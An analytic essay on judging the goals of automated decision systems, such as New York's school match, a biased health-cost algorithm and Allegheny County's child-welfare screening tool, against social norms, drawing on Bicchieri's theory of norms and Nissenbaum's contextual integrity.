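# Checking the goals of automated decision systems against social norms, and deciding which norms apply

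## Decision systems, their goals and the two questions

A decision system is software, together with the organisation around it, that makes decisions about people or guides the officials who make them. A shop uses one when a credit score decides whether a customer may pay by invoice. Hospitals can use them to assign patients to beds, and police forces to plan patrols. By 2018 New York City was running systems that placed pupils in secondary schools, ranked buildings for fire inspection and flagged people for suspected welfare fraud. Somebody chose the goal of each of these systems, and a goal can be badly chosen even if the code has no faults.

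The definition should include the organisation because the same software can serve different purposes depending on who uses it. Krüger and Lischka (2018), in *Machines in the Service of Humankind*, a working paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, give the example of a Chicago list that scored people by their risk of involvement in crime. It began as a prevention tool, but the police later used it in investigations. It also matters little whether the software makes the final decision. According to studies the paper cites, officials who may overrule a recommendation rarely do, partly because justifying a departure takes time.

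### Three ways to automate a decision

The simplest way to automate a decision is to turn existing written rules into code, as government agencies do when they use software to work out who is eligible for a benefit. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a book on fairness and machine learning, describes how even this can go wrong. Policies are often vaguer than code allows, so programmers fill the gaps and end up making policy themselves. Code also can't account for facts that nobody foresaw. For example, one system for deciding whether sick people should get a state-provided carer had a field for foot problems, and an assessor entered "none" for one person because that person was an amputee.

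When people make decisions by judgement rather than written rules, a developer can train software to imitate them. An essay-marking program of this kind learns from human graders' marks. Its goal is to match those marks, so it learns to reward whatever the graders rewarded, including things they would not have openly defended.

In the chapter's remaining method, software searches past records for patterns that predict an outcome, without needing written rules or human judgements to copy. Decisions then follow the prediction. For example, a lender can use records of who repaid to derive a rule for who gets credit. Somebody has to choose which outcome to predict. Krüger and Lischka imagine an employer who selects applicants by how long they are likely to stay. Women leave jobs more often than men after the birth of a child, so rejecting women would follow logically from that target. Length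 of stay is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the employer cares about, and data cannot settle whether it is a good one.

### The form of an optimisation problem

Mathematicians have a standard way to write down a goal. Choose a decision *x* from the set *X* of possible decisions so as to

maximise *f*(*x*), subject to *g*₁(*x*) ≤ *b*₁, …, *g*ₘ(*x*) ≤ *b*ₘ.

Here *f* is the objective function, the formula whose value the system makes as large as it can. Minimising a quantity is the same as maximising its negative. Each inequality is a constraint, a condition that every permitted decision must meet. The system will give up some of one thing in the objective to gain more of another, but it will never violate a constraint to increase *f*.

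In a system that assigns pupils to schools, *x* is a complete list of which pupil goes to which school, *f*(*x*) might count the pupils who get their first choice, and one constraint per school prevents it from admitting more pupils than it has places. When software learns from past records, *x* is the prediction rule itself and *f* measures how well the rule fits the records. Rules coded by hand may not maximise anything, in which case the form describes what the people who drafted them wanted to achieve.

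### New York's school places

Krüger and Lischka's main example is the system that assigns New York's eighth-graders to high schools. It is a good example, though the facts are more complicated than they describe.

Until 2003, each pupil in New York City could list up to five programmes out of more than 500, and schools sent out offers in three rounds of letters. *The New York City High School Match* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth, 2005), written by economists who helped to redesign the process, reports that only about 50,000 pupils got an offer at first, and about 17,000 of those got several. Three rounds were too few to clear the backlog, and about 30,000 pupils ended up at a school they had not listed.

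The new procedure uses ranked lists from both pupils and schools, and schools cannot see where a pupil ranked them. Each pupil applies to the school at the top of her list. Each school provisionally holds the applicants it ranks highest, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest. Rejected pupils apply to their next choice, and each school repeats the selection among its new applicants and those it is already holding. The procedure stops when no school rejects anyone. The result is stable, meaning that no pupil and school that were not matched with each other would both prefer to be.

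In the first year, only about 3,000 pupils got no school they had chosen. Krüger and Lischka, who give the fall as 31,000 to 3,000, describe these as pupils without any school, but the city did place them, mostly in their neighbourhood schools. The matching procedure was also only partly responsible for the improvement. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues attribute much of it to longer lists (twelve choices instead of five) and to giving each pupil a single offer. Still, Abdulkadiroğlu, Agarwal and Pathak (2017), in *The Welfare Effects of Coordinated Assignment*, estimated that the new system achieved 80% of the largest possible gain in pupils' total welfare over sending every pupil to the neighbourhood school. The pupils most likely to have lost out under the old system gained most.

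So the system did what its designers wanted. The trouble that interests Krüger and Lischka is that it also sent pupils with low grades to schools with low ratings. Their source is the New York City Independent Budget Office's *Preferences and Outcomes* (2016), a study by a city agency that analyses public spending and services. The study divided applicants into thirds by their seventh-grade mathematics scores and compared where they applied with where they went in 2011–12:

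| Pupils by maths score | Got their first choice | Average graduation rate of first-choice school | Average graduation rate of assigned school |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest third | 58% | 76% | 68% |
| Middle third | 54% | 82% | 73% |
| Top third | 53% | 89% | 81% |

Low-scoring pupils got their first choice slightly more often than anyone else. They went to weaker schools mainly because they had asked for them. But their choices depended on which middle school they attended. Low scorers at the strongest third of middle schools put down first-choice schools with an average graduation rate of 80%, against 74% for low scorers at the weakest third. The budget office suggests information, guidance from staff and the influence of classmates as reasons. If that is right, a system that faithfully satisfies preferences also passes on any inequality that shaped them.

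Krüger and Lischka write that the budget office doubted whether satisfying individual wishes was the most useful goal for society, but the study contains no such doubt. It concludes that the process fulfils its task well, and that changing the algorithm would not remove the link between pupils' backgrounds and their schools. The challenge to the goal is Krüger and Lischka's own and has to be judged on its own merits.

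Preferences are not the whole explanation either. The Markup's *NYC's School Algorithms Cement Segregation. This Data Shows How* (2021) found that Black and Latino pupils who applied to the top-performing selective schools were admitted at much lower rates than white and Asian applicants. The reporters had no access to applicants' grades or test scores, so they could not tell how much of the gap these explained. The schools' rankings, which enter the match as fixed inputs, also shape the outcome.

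### Four pupils and two schools

The budget office's claim about the algorithm is true if "the algorithm" means the matching steps and everyone's rankings stay the same. A very small example shows that the claim is false if the city may also change the system's goal.

Schools 1 and 2 have two places each. Two high-scoring pupils prefer school 1. Two low-scoring pupils prefer school 2, which is nearer to their homes. There are six ways to fill the four places:

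| Pupils in school 1 | Number of such assignments | First choices met | Both schools mixed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both high scorers | 1 | 4 of 4 | No |
| One high scorer, one low scorer | 4 | 2 of 4 | Yes |
| Both low scorers | 1 | 0 of 4 | No |

If *f* counts first choices and the only constraints are the numbers of places, the best assignment is the top row. Everybody is happy and the schools are completely separate. Now add one constraint, that no school may take more than one high scorer. Only the middle row survives, and two pupils lose the school they wanted. (The new problem has four equally good answers, so the city would also need some way, such as a lottery, to decide which two.)

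A programmer could implement both versions without error and their results would still differ, so the city could not decide which one to prefer by testing the code.

The real system has always contained a bit of both. The match treats stability as a constraint, so it does not simply maximise first choices. In a later paper, Abdulkadiroglu, Pathak and Roth measured how much efficiency can be lost by requiring stability and preserving the incentive to rank honestly. Some programmes also had a mixing rule from before the redesign, which gave 16% of their places to top readers, 68% to middling ones and 16% to weak ones. But such a rule can only mix the pupils who apply, and over two-thirds of the top third in mathematics put a selective programme first.

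New York has since changed the schools' side of the match several times. In December 2020, according to the New York City Office of the Mayor's *Mayor de Blasio and Chancellor Carranza Announce 2021-22 School Year Admissions Process* (2020), the city began to abolish the priority that about 250 high schools gave to applicants from particular areas, but let selective schools keep their academic criteria. It also sorted applicants to the selective schools into tiers by grade, and anyone averaging 85% or more was in the top tier. Chalkbeat's *How the NYC high school admissions process sorts kids by race* (2024) reports that the share of Black and Latino pupils among those admitted to the 27 most selective of these schools rose from 28% in 2020 to 40% in 2022. The share fell to 35% after a new schools chancellor narrowed the top tier, arguing that pupils with the highest marks should not have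 to enter a lottery with everybody else. The tiers may not account for all of the movement, because the pandemic disrupted grading and testing in the same years. But its direction fits the four-pupil case, where changing which pupils a school must rank equally changes who gets in.

Zimmer (2026) explains in *The high school hunt* that pupils in the current round may list as many programmes as they like, and that the first priority group at selective schools includes those in the top 15% of their class or with an average of at least 94.67. In the previous round, 58% of applicants got an offer from their first choice and 82% from one of their top three. These figures are good if the goal is to satisfy preferences, but they don't measure mixing.

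### Choosing a goal and carrying it out

Krüger and Lischka accordingly treat the choice of a goal and its implementation as separate sources of risk (they add a third, a lack of diversity among systems). The separation is useful because the two kinds of failure need different remedies. Over twenty years, British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud on the evidence of flawed software. People could see what was wrong without debating the purpose of the accounts, and the remedy was to find the fault and overturn the convictions. An engineer could check every line of the software that allocates New York's school places and find nothing to repair, yet a parent could still object to its goal.

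The line between a system's goal and its implementation is not always clear. Krüger and Lischka discuss a trial of face recognition at Berlin's Südkreuz station under the heading of implementation. The police wanted the cameras to catch as many wanted people as possible and to stop as few innocent people as possible, but no system can fully achieve both. With 160,000 passengers a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% means about 1,600 people wrongly picked out daily. Somebody has to set the score above which the system raises an alarm. That choice is better treated as part of the goal than as a technical setting, because it determines how many innocent people the police will stop for each suspect they find. Krüger and Lischka partly concede this when they call implementation here closely bound to the definition of goals. A workable test is to suppose that the system does exactly what its full specification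 requires, and to count any complaint that remains as a complaint about the goal.

### Whether a goal can be checked, and who decides

Complaints of that sort raise two questions. The first is whether anyone can check a system's goal against the norms of the society where the system runs, much as an engineer checks code against a specification. The second is who decides which norms apply when people hold different ones. Answering the first question does not settle the second. Even if a reviewer proved that New York's match satisfies a norm of parental choice and violates a norm of equal opportunity, the city would still have to decide which norm should take priority.

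Krüger and Lischka give both questions the same answer. They argue that no set of goals suits every system. Designers must turn ideas such as "a good employee" or "a relevant news story" into numbers, and people rarely share a clear view of what those ideas mean. They conclude that the law should set goals only sparingly, and that people must negotiate the goal for each system in a broad discussion that includes anyone it may affect. For New York, they want a political process that aims at consensus and involves as many citizens as possible.

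The premises are plausible but don't fully support the conclusion. Even if no one goal suits every system, a city could set some rules once, such as that no public service may make a child's prospects depend on her postcode, and apply them to its schools and clinics without negotiating again each time. Krüger and Lischka themselves mention Germany's equal-treatment law, which binds employers generally, so a hiring system that breaks it fails whatever its stakeholders have agreed. Their position also contains a tension, because a reviewer can't check a goal against social norms until the negotiation is over if that is where the norms emerge.

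The debate over which norms apply may not end in consensus. Gould (2026), in *After being booed at integration forum, NYC chancellor praised*, reports that in October 2026 supporters of integration booed New York City's schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, for defending parents' choice. Less than a week later, parents on a citywide high school council thanked him for it. One side points to data showing that selective admissions produce schools that are disproportionately white, Asian and affluent, while the other argues that pupils deserve the more rigorous teaching those schools provide. The city's first detailed education plan under its current mayor, with a section on integration, is due within weeks, according to Kim (2026), in *Mamdani's schools chancellor to announce NYC education plan. Will it satisfy critics?* Even if the two sides still disagree then, somebody will have to set the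 admission rules for the next year's applicants.

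## What a system's optimisation goal consists of

People use the word "goal" for at least six parts of a decision system, so two people who argue about a system's goal may mean different parts. All six are easy to find in an American health programme that offered extra care to patients with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) investigates the software that chose the patients, and *Racism In, Racism Out* (Science for the People) describes how the programme used the software's scores.

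| What people call the goal | What it is | In the health programme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated purpose | What the people responsible say the system is for | Finding patients with complex health needs and helping them |
| Target variable | The measurable quantity the system predicts | A patient's future health care costs |
| Objective function, with its weights | The formula whose value the system makes as large or small as it can | The error in predicted costs, as small as possible |
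| Constraints | Conditions that every permitted decision must meet | The software may not use a patient's race |
| Threshold | The score above which the system acts | The 97th percentile for automatic enrolment, the 55th for referral to the patient's own doctor |
| Operator's incentive | What the organisation running the system gains from it | Fewer expensive emergencies to pay for |

The last row is an inference: whoever pays for a patient's care usually saves money if the patient stays out of hospital.

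The optimisation goal itself consists of the middle four rows. Together they determine which patients the software picks, and changing any one of them can change the list. The stated purpose and the incentive play no direct part in the selection. The stated purpose gives outsiders a standard for judging the other parts, and the incentive may explain why the people in charge were content with a particular target variable.

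### Cost in place of illness

Obermeyer and colleagues could see the scores, the formula's objective and the patients' medical records, which outside critics of such software rarely can. They could therefore compare what the software predicted with how ill people were. According to *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?*, a summary by the American health research foundation NIHCM, the study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of one large health system. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. The Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney failure.

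The cause was the use of spending as the target variable. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients, and the software treated low spending as a sign of good health. Even equal spending did not mean equal need. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that more of the money spent on Black patients went on interventions such as emergency visits for diabetes.

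The system's constraints satisfied a norm against using race, but its target breached a norm of equal help for equal illness. A reviewer could easily have passed it anyway. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) points out that the software predicted costs equally well for both groups. Even the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help might have looked generous, at 17.7% compared with about 12% of the people in the study. More accurate predictions of cost would not have corrected this, because the costs themselves were unequal.

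To find out how much this mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction, replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure measures the size of the gap, though people often quote it as if a repaired programme had achieved it.

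The researchers reduced the bias by changing what the software predicted. When they included the number of chronic illnesses a patient was likely to have in the next year, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%, according to NIHCM. Chicago Booth, the business school, reports 86%. It adds that the manufacturer had confirmed the bias across more than 3.5 million patients before working with the researchers on a new score.

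To make such errors easier to catch, the 2025 study of implicit and explicit biases tested a method for detecting a misleading target variable from a small sample of 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data. In *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination*, La Cava, Cohen and Aysola (2025) describe a US federal rule, issued in May 2024, that bans discrimination through software and other tools that support decisions about patients' care. Health providers had until May 2025 to comply. The health department, HHS, has told them they have a continuing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify the risk of discrimination in the tools they use. La Cava and colleagues warn that political uncertainty about enforcement makes it hard to plan.

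### Values inside the mathematics

The health programme is one of many examples in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (2023), where Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum trace the value judgements people make when turning a practical problem into an optimisation problem. They class it as mismeasurement that errs in the same direction for a whole group. Random errors can also do damage. Investors who tried a famous method for choosing the best mix of assets often did worse than if they had split their money equally, because the method favoured the assets with the highest estimated returns, and those estimates tended to be bad. Maximising makes random errors more harmful, because the option that looks best is more likely than others to rank highly because of an error in its favour.

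An optimisation goal can also omit a value entirely. Laufer and colleagues imagine a shirt maker that chooses its textile supplier by minimising cost, and so moves to a factory with dangerous working conditions. The designer may have forgotten about the workers or decided to ignore them. The formula is the same in both cases, so assigning blame requires evidence about the designer.

A designer who includes a value in a system must decide whether to make it a constraint or part of the objective. A constraint gives no reason to exceed the required minimum. If a city requires a housing developer to include a minimum number of cheap flats, a developer who maximises profit will probably build exactly that number. Putting a value in the objective can cause a different problem, because the value may be pursued at the expense of everything else. A car designed only to maximise safety would never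 move, so car companies that claim to build the safest cars they can must also have other goals.

Laufer and colleagues treat the choice between a constraint and a weight as highly consequential, and a small calculation supports them. Suppose the first evening bus to a poor district loses a company €10, the second €20, the third €30 and so on. The city can require at least four buses, which is a constraint, or pay the company €48 per bus, which puts a weight on access. Either way the company runs four, because the fifth would lose €50. If fuel prices then double every loss, the payment produces only two buses, and if the losses halve instead, it produces nine. The constraint produces four in both cases. Two designs that give the same result when inspected can therefore lead to very different treatment of people a year later. A constraint suits a value with a minimum that nobody should fall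 below, while a weight makes more sense where extra amounts keep doing good and the city can tolerate a bad year.

Laufer and colleagues finally warn that calling a decision "optimal" does not justify it unless one also defends the objective and the constraints. Someone who has already made a decision can always construct a problem to which it is the best answer, most simply by letting *f* equal 1 for that decision and 0 for every other. And if a programmer replaces "maximise" with "minimise", the worst plan for the original purpose becomes the optimal one.

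This is right, but the word "optimal" is still useful. Once a city has published its formula, a proof that a plan is optimal shows that no other permitted plan scores better on that formula. Critics also have a specific formula to reject. Laufer and colleagues object to using "optimal" without saying which goal the system pursued, in areas such as university admissions or criminal sentencing where people dispute the goals.

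### What a threshold decides

A system with a well-chosen target and a good formula can still do harm if its operator sets the threshold badly. Police tried out face recognition at Berlin's Südkreuz station, where a 1% false-match rate would produce 1,600 false alarms a day. If officers stopped everyone the system picked out, each false alarm would lead to a wrongful stop. Officers could prevent some of these stops by comparing the faces themselves first.

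Whether anyone should accept this depends partly on what the police get in return. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 20 wanted people pass through each day and that the operator can choose between two thresholds:

| Threshold | False-match rate | Wanted people recognised | False alarms a day | Correct alarms a day | Share of alarms that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower | 1% | 80% | 1,600 | 16 | 1% |
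| Higher | 0.1% | 60% | 160 | 12 | 7% |

With the lower threshold, a supplier could truthfully advertise that the system clears 99% of innocent passengers, even though 99% of its alarms would be false. Raising the threshold spares 1,440 people a false alarm but misses four more suspects, so an operator who keeps the lower one accepts 360 false alarms for each extra suspect found. This ratio works as a weight, although it isn't in the face-matching formula, and an engineer can't calculate the right value from the images.

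The health programme set its threshold as a rank, enrolling the top 3%. This fixed the number of places in advance, so the programme would help no more people even if the whole population became sicker.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, uses a scoring tool whose builders and critics have documented almost every part of its goal. State law requires the county to investigate allegations of abuse or severe neglect, but the county can often choose whether to investigate other reports of suspected child neglect. Since August 2016, the staff who screen these other reports have had a score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which to investigate.

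On an early version of its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services gave the tool the "singular goal of improving child safety". In a later review of research, the department (2024) listed three objectives: to miss fewer signs of danger, to carry out fewer intrusive investigations where risk is low, and to make screeners more consistent in how they use data. The first two can conflict, and the threshold determines how much of one the county gives up for the other.

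No database records child safety, so the builders needed a proxy. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), the methodology report on the second version, explains that the first version predicted whether a child would be placed outside the home within two years and whether somebody would report the child again after the county had dismissed the first report. Staff saw whichever score was higher. The builders later dropped the prediction of repeat reports, partly because families in custody disputes can attract many calls. Black children are also most over-represented at the reporting stage, and the prediction added nothing when the builders compared scores with hospital records of injuries. This left court-ordered removal from home as the only target variable.

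Officials and a judge decide whether to remove a child from home, so a model trained on removals may predict how the authorities will respond to a family rather than how much danger the child is in. Vaithianathan and colleagues accept this possibility and used hospital records to test it. Children in the high-risk group had 1.73 times the odds of a later medical visit for an injury, so the score seems to capture some real danger. But the odds ratio was 1.41 for Black children and 1.89 for other children, which suggests that the score captures less of the danger to Black children.

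The builders also tested whether the score predicted cancer visits, which a model of neglect should not do, and found no strong link overall. But in their data, non-Black children in the high-risk group had 1.68 times the odds of a cancer visit (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 2.43). The score may partly reflect general ill health or how often families use hospitals.

The builders chose between candidate models by their AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child whom a court later removes than to one whom no court removes. Random guessing would give 50%, and the second version reached about 76%. The AUC measures how well a model ranks children, regardless of which records it uses.

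For *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Samant, Shemtov and colleagues (2023) obtained the county's data and weights and retrained the model without records of juvenile probation. The AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737, a negligible loss. Yet 27% of reports about Black households involved somebody with such a record, compared with 9% of reports about other households. Leaving the records out would also have reduced the share of the affected families labelled high risk by more than 10%. Since the two models score almost the same on the objective function, including the records is a policy choice that the county can't defend by pointing to accuracy.

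The auditors also object that some records count against people permanently. A parent who once spent time in the county jail, even without a conviction, cannot remove that record from the calculation. Here too, the AUC fell only to 0.737 when the auditors retrained the model without such records.

Another design choice is how to use the predictions. The software scores each child, but staff see a single result for the household, based on the highest-scoring child. When that score is 18 or more and there is a child under 16, the default is to investigate unless a supervisor overrides it. Scores of 18 to 20 cover the top 15% of children in the reference data, but Vaithianathan and colleagues put 24% of reports in the high-risk group. One likely reason is that a family with several children has several chances to reach 18.

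Samant and colleagues calculated that this way of combining scores would label 33% of Black households and 20% of others high risk. Family size does not explain the gap, because Black households scored higher on average than other households with the same number of children. Even among children with a score of 20, fewer than half were later removed from their homes.

The county had already commissioned an ethical review, Dare and Gambrill's *Ethical Analysis* (2017). Dare and Gambrill argued that staff must make these decisions with or without a tool, so the tool should be compared with how they would decide otherwise. They argued that it makes fewer errors than professionals or manual checklists do, so fewer families are wrongly suspected and fewer children are left in danger, and that not using it would therefore be an ethical problem. They judged the tool ethically appropriate, subject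 to recommendations about training, monitoring and resources. They worried less about racial bias in the data than they would have in policing, because a high score leads only to further inquiry and to help. In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), the department agreed and added that the score should never override a worker's clinical judgement.

The argument works well against someone who would rather have no tool at all. It is much weaker against Samant and colleagues' findings, because the alternative there is the same tool without the probation records, and the two are almost equally accurate. Accuracy here also means accuracy in predicting removals, so the premise about errors holds only to the extent that removal is a good target variable. Families may not experience an investigation as help. The county's 2024 review cites discussion groups in which parents, lawyers and social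 workers worried that such tools reinforce the punitive side of child welfare agencies.

Two findings on race and the tool could both be correct because they measure different things. AP (2022), the news agency, reported Carnegie Mellon University research which found that in its first years the tool flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for a "mandatory" investigation. The county disputes parts of that report. Its 2024 review cites a study in which the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates, among the highest-risk reports, fell from 10.6% to 1.8% with the tool. Two of the three researchers behind that study had helped to build the tool, although a separate evaluation also found smaller gaps. The Carnegie Mellon research measured what the tool recommended, while the study cited by the county compared staff decisions made with the tool to earlier ones. According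 to AP, staff disagreed with the scores about a third of the time.

The staff's habits therefore help to determine where the threshold lies in practice. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found from transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that the caseworkers ignored middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. They were unlikely to change a decision to match a score. They attributed disagreements to the software relying too much on the past and having too little information about the family's situation.

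At the end of October 2026, Allegheny County still described the tool as in use. The department's current *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The earlier version described it as the chance of a placement outside the home, and in 2024 the county still said that the model predicts removal by a judge. Unless the county has changed the model since then, it now presents the tool's purpose as the target variable, and a parent who reads the page would not learn that the score predicts a court's decision.

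### Copied decisions and written instructions

The definition of an optimisation goal fits these systems fairly well. It also fits software that imitates people, such as the essay-marking program that copies human graders, though less obviously, because nobody has specified what makes an essay good. As Laufer and colleagues explain, training a model usually means choosing its parameters to minimise a loss, such as the sum of the squared differences between its predictions and the data. For the essay-marking program, the target variable is the human grader's decision, and the objective is to differ from that decision as little as possible.

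Imitating people's decisions is a real goal, because a program that pursues it can distort the values of the people it copies. Suppose officials refused 70% of applications of a certain kind and granted 30%, and that nothing in the records separates the two groups. A program that refused 70% at random would disagree with the officials 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), while one that refused everybody would disagree only 30% of the time. If the objective is to minimise disagreements, the program that refuses everybody is the better imitation, even though none of the officials did that. The Allegheny tool is also partly an imitation, since it learns from past removals.

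A language model is a harder case. Developers train it on huge amounts of text so that it can produce text, and an office can use it for decisions just by writing instructions. Suppose a county replaced its scoring tool with a language model and told it to recommend an investigation if a child seems to be in serious danger, but to treat anonymous reports with caution. The developers minimised a loss when they trained the model, but they did so for general use, not specifically for child welfare in that county. The county has supplied a purpose without attaching a number to "serious danger" or a weight to "caution". Because the model may fail to follow instructions, even an outright ban is a constraint in the strict sense only if other code checks each answer and blocks any that breaks the rule.

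Such a system arguably has no optimisation goal for its task until somebody measures how well different versions perform and chooses between them on that basis. If the county tries twenty wordings of the instructions on a thousand old reports and keeps the one whose recommendations best match later removals, it has solved an optimisation problem in which *x* is the wording, *f* is the match and the target variable is again a court's decision. If an official instead writes the instructions and nobody scores the results, a reviewer can compare both the instructions and the decisions with a norm, but there is no objective function for the task to examine.

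## What a social norm is, and which norms can judge a goal

To compare a system's goal with a norm, a reviewer has to know what a norm is and how to tell whether a society has one. People use the word for anything from a statute to a habit. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri proposed a narrower definition in "The Rules We Live By", the opening chapter of her 2006 book *The Grammar of Society*. In her account, a social norm depends on what people expect of one another, and a reviewer can ask people about those expectations.

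### Bicchieri's definition

Consider a walk-in clinic where doctors see patients in order of arrival. Each patient would gain by pushing in, but if they all did it they would all be worse off. Social norms belong to situations like this, where interests conflict but people can gain by cooperating. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough of its members know that the rule exists and applies to the situation, and prefer to follow it on condition that they hold two expectations:

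- an empirical expectation, which is the belief that enough other people follow the rule
- a normative expectation, which is the belief that enough other people expect them to follow it. (For some people this is sufficient. Others will conform only if they also believe that those people might punish or reward them.)

A norm can therefore exist while nobody follows it. If patients start pushing in, a woman who used to queue may stop, but she would queue again if the others did. The norm exists as long as enough people are like her. Bicchieri cites a study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and put them under an obligation. An observer would not have seen them returning favours, yet only a norm of returning favours explains why they avoided help.

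Bicchieri uses game theory to show how expectations affect whether people follow a norm. Suppose two patients each score 3 if both queue and 1 if both push in, while a patient who pushes in alone scores 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each patient then scores higher by pushing in, whatever the other does. But a patient who follows the norm would most like both to queue, then both to push in, then to push in alone, and would least like to queue while the other pushes in. Her best choice is therefore to do whatever she expects the other patient to do. This makes norms fragile, and a decision system could damage one by accident. If the clinic's software visibly calls late arrivals first, patients may conclude that nobody respects the order any more.

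### How a norm differs from a habit, a law or a value

| | Example at the clinic | What would make a patient drop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social norm | Waiting one's turn | Believing that others push in, or that nobody minds |
| Habit | Arriving at eight, when the bus is empty | A new bus timetable |
| Legal rule | A regulation that emergencies go first | Repeal of the regulation |
| Moral principle | Not leaving someone to die to save oneself a wait | Becoming convinced that the principle is wrong |
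| Value | Fairness | Ceasing to care about fairness |
| Preference | Wanting to see the doctor before lunch | A change of plans |

Bicchieri points out that people in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and expect each other to, but would wear them even without that expectation, so this is a shared habit and not a social norm. Legal rules carry formal penalties, whereas social norms have only informal ones, such as gossip or ostracism, or none at all. People who hold a moral principle are committed to it whatever others do, though Bicchieri concedes that they can lose even this commitment where murder is an everyday event.

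The same rule can be a social norm for one person and a moral principle for another. One patient queues because the others do, while another queues because they think pushing in is wrong, even if everyone else does it. A reviewer who only counts how many people queue can't tell these two reasons apart.

Values are more general than norms. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) describes values as orienting people's preferences, and norms as defining the conduct they expect in a specific context. Fairness could support treating patients in order of arrival or treating the sickest first, so a receptionist can't decide whom to call next from fairness alone. A norm specifies which patient goes next, which makes it a more precise test of a goal. But each norm applies only in some situations. People with sore throats who insist on their turn will let someone having a heart attack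 go first, so a reviewer has to check that a norm covers the decisions the system makes.

### The missing premise

Suppose the clinic installs software whose goal is to minimise the average wait. Three patients with equally urgent complaints arrive just before opening. The earliest needs 40 minutes with the doctor and the others need 10 each. In order of arrival they would wait 0, 40 and 50 minutes, an average of 30. The software calls the quick cases first, so they wait 0 and 10 minutes and the earliest arrival waits 20, an average of 10. She objects:

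1. To achieve its goal, the software calls patients out of turn.
2. Most people here hold a norm that equally urgent patients go in order of arrival.
3. So the goal breaches a widely held norm.
4. So the goal is wrong.

A reviewer can check the premises by reading the formula and asking people about the norm. These premises establish that the goal breaches the norm, but to conclude that the goal is wrong, the reviewer must also show that the norm is justified. A norm can meet Bicchieri's definition without being justified, because the definition mentions only what people believe and prefer.

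A norm can be widely held and still be unjustified, as housing segregation shows. In many American towns in the twentieth century, white owners and letting agents customarily kept Black families out of white areas. Suppose an agency in such a town had used software that offered each flat to whoever had waited longest. If being widely held were enough to justify a norm, that goal would have been wrong because it breached the custom, while software that imitated the agency's past lettings would have been acceptable. Anyone who judges a goal by a norm therefore has to defend that particular norm.

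Under this definition, segregation could have been the norm of the whole town even though Black families rejected it. People can count as followers of a norm because they fear punishment, and Bicchieri notes that one group often imposes norms on another in this way. A family that avoided a street for fear of violence would have helped meet the conditions for the norm to exist.

People can also sustain a norm that most of them privately dislike, because each thinks the others approve, so finding a norm doesn't prove that people approve of it. Bicchieri suggests that veiling may be an example where many women dislike wearing a veil but take other women's veils as a sign of conviction. When researchers asked landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s whether they would rent a flat to an unmarried couple, all said yes, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would.

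### What a breach can still show

Breaching a norm may still be evidence against a goal, though other evidence can outweigh it. A rule that people have followed for a long time has probably solved some problem for them, and a designer may not know what the problem was. The strength of this evidence depends on whom the rule disadvantages. Anyone may arrive early at a clinic one day and late the next, so a lasting practice of queuing there has probably suited most of the people who follow it. Under segregation, the same families lost every time and had little power to change the rule, so its survival is almost no evidence in its favour.

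Law is a firmer starting point because legal rules are written down and a recognised body has made them. A reviewer can treat these rules, such as equal-treatment law, as a minimum that every goal has to meet. Courts also review whether a measure is proportionate to its purpose. But meeting the legal minimum doesn't make a goal acceptable, because law leaves out some social norms and can itself be unjust. Most countries have no statute about waiting-room queues, and American states once had laws that required segregation.

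For norms that the law doesn't cover, a reviewer can use a method that the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. The reviewer moves back and forth between judgements about particular cases and general principles, revising either until they fit together. For example, "first come, first served" seems right for sore throats but wrong for heart attacks, so the principle becomes "order of arrival among the equally urgent". Then someone points out that patients from a district with one bus an hour can never be early. People either change the principle again or decide that they can accept this result. The custom of segregation is hard to justify by this method, because it conflicts with the principle that race should not determine where a family can live, and its defenders would struggle to find a principle they would accept if it were applied to themselves. The method's weakness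 is that careful people who start from different judgements may settle on different principles.

### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, a procedure she developed for privacy, gives established norms some weight without making them final. The norms govern flows of information, and *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes each flow by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information and the conditions of the transfer. A patient's diagnosis can properly go to a specialist in confidence. If it goes to an employer instead, the recipient has changed and the flow probably breaches a norm.

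A breach counts against the new practice but doesn't settle the matter. The reviewer then compares the old and new practices by their effects on everyone's interests, by ethical and political values such as fairness and freedom, and, most distinctively, by the purposes of the setting. For example, patients who fear that their records will leak may lie to doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and other people's. Confidentiality therefore serves the purpose of medicine as well as the patient's interests. The same purpose can also count against a patient's wishes, as when doctors report an infectious disease to health officials.

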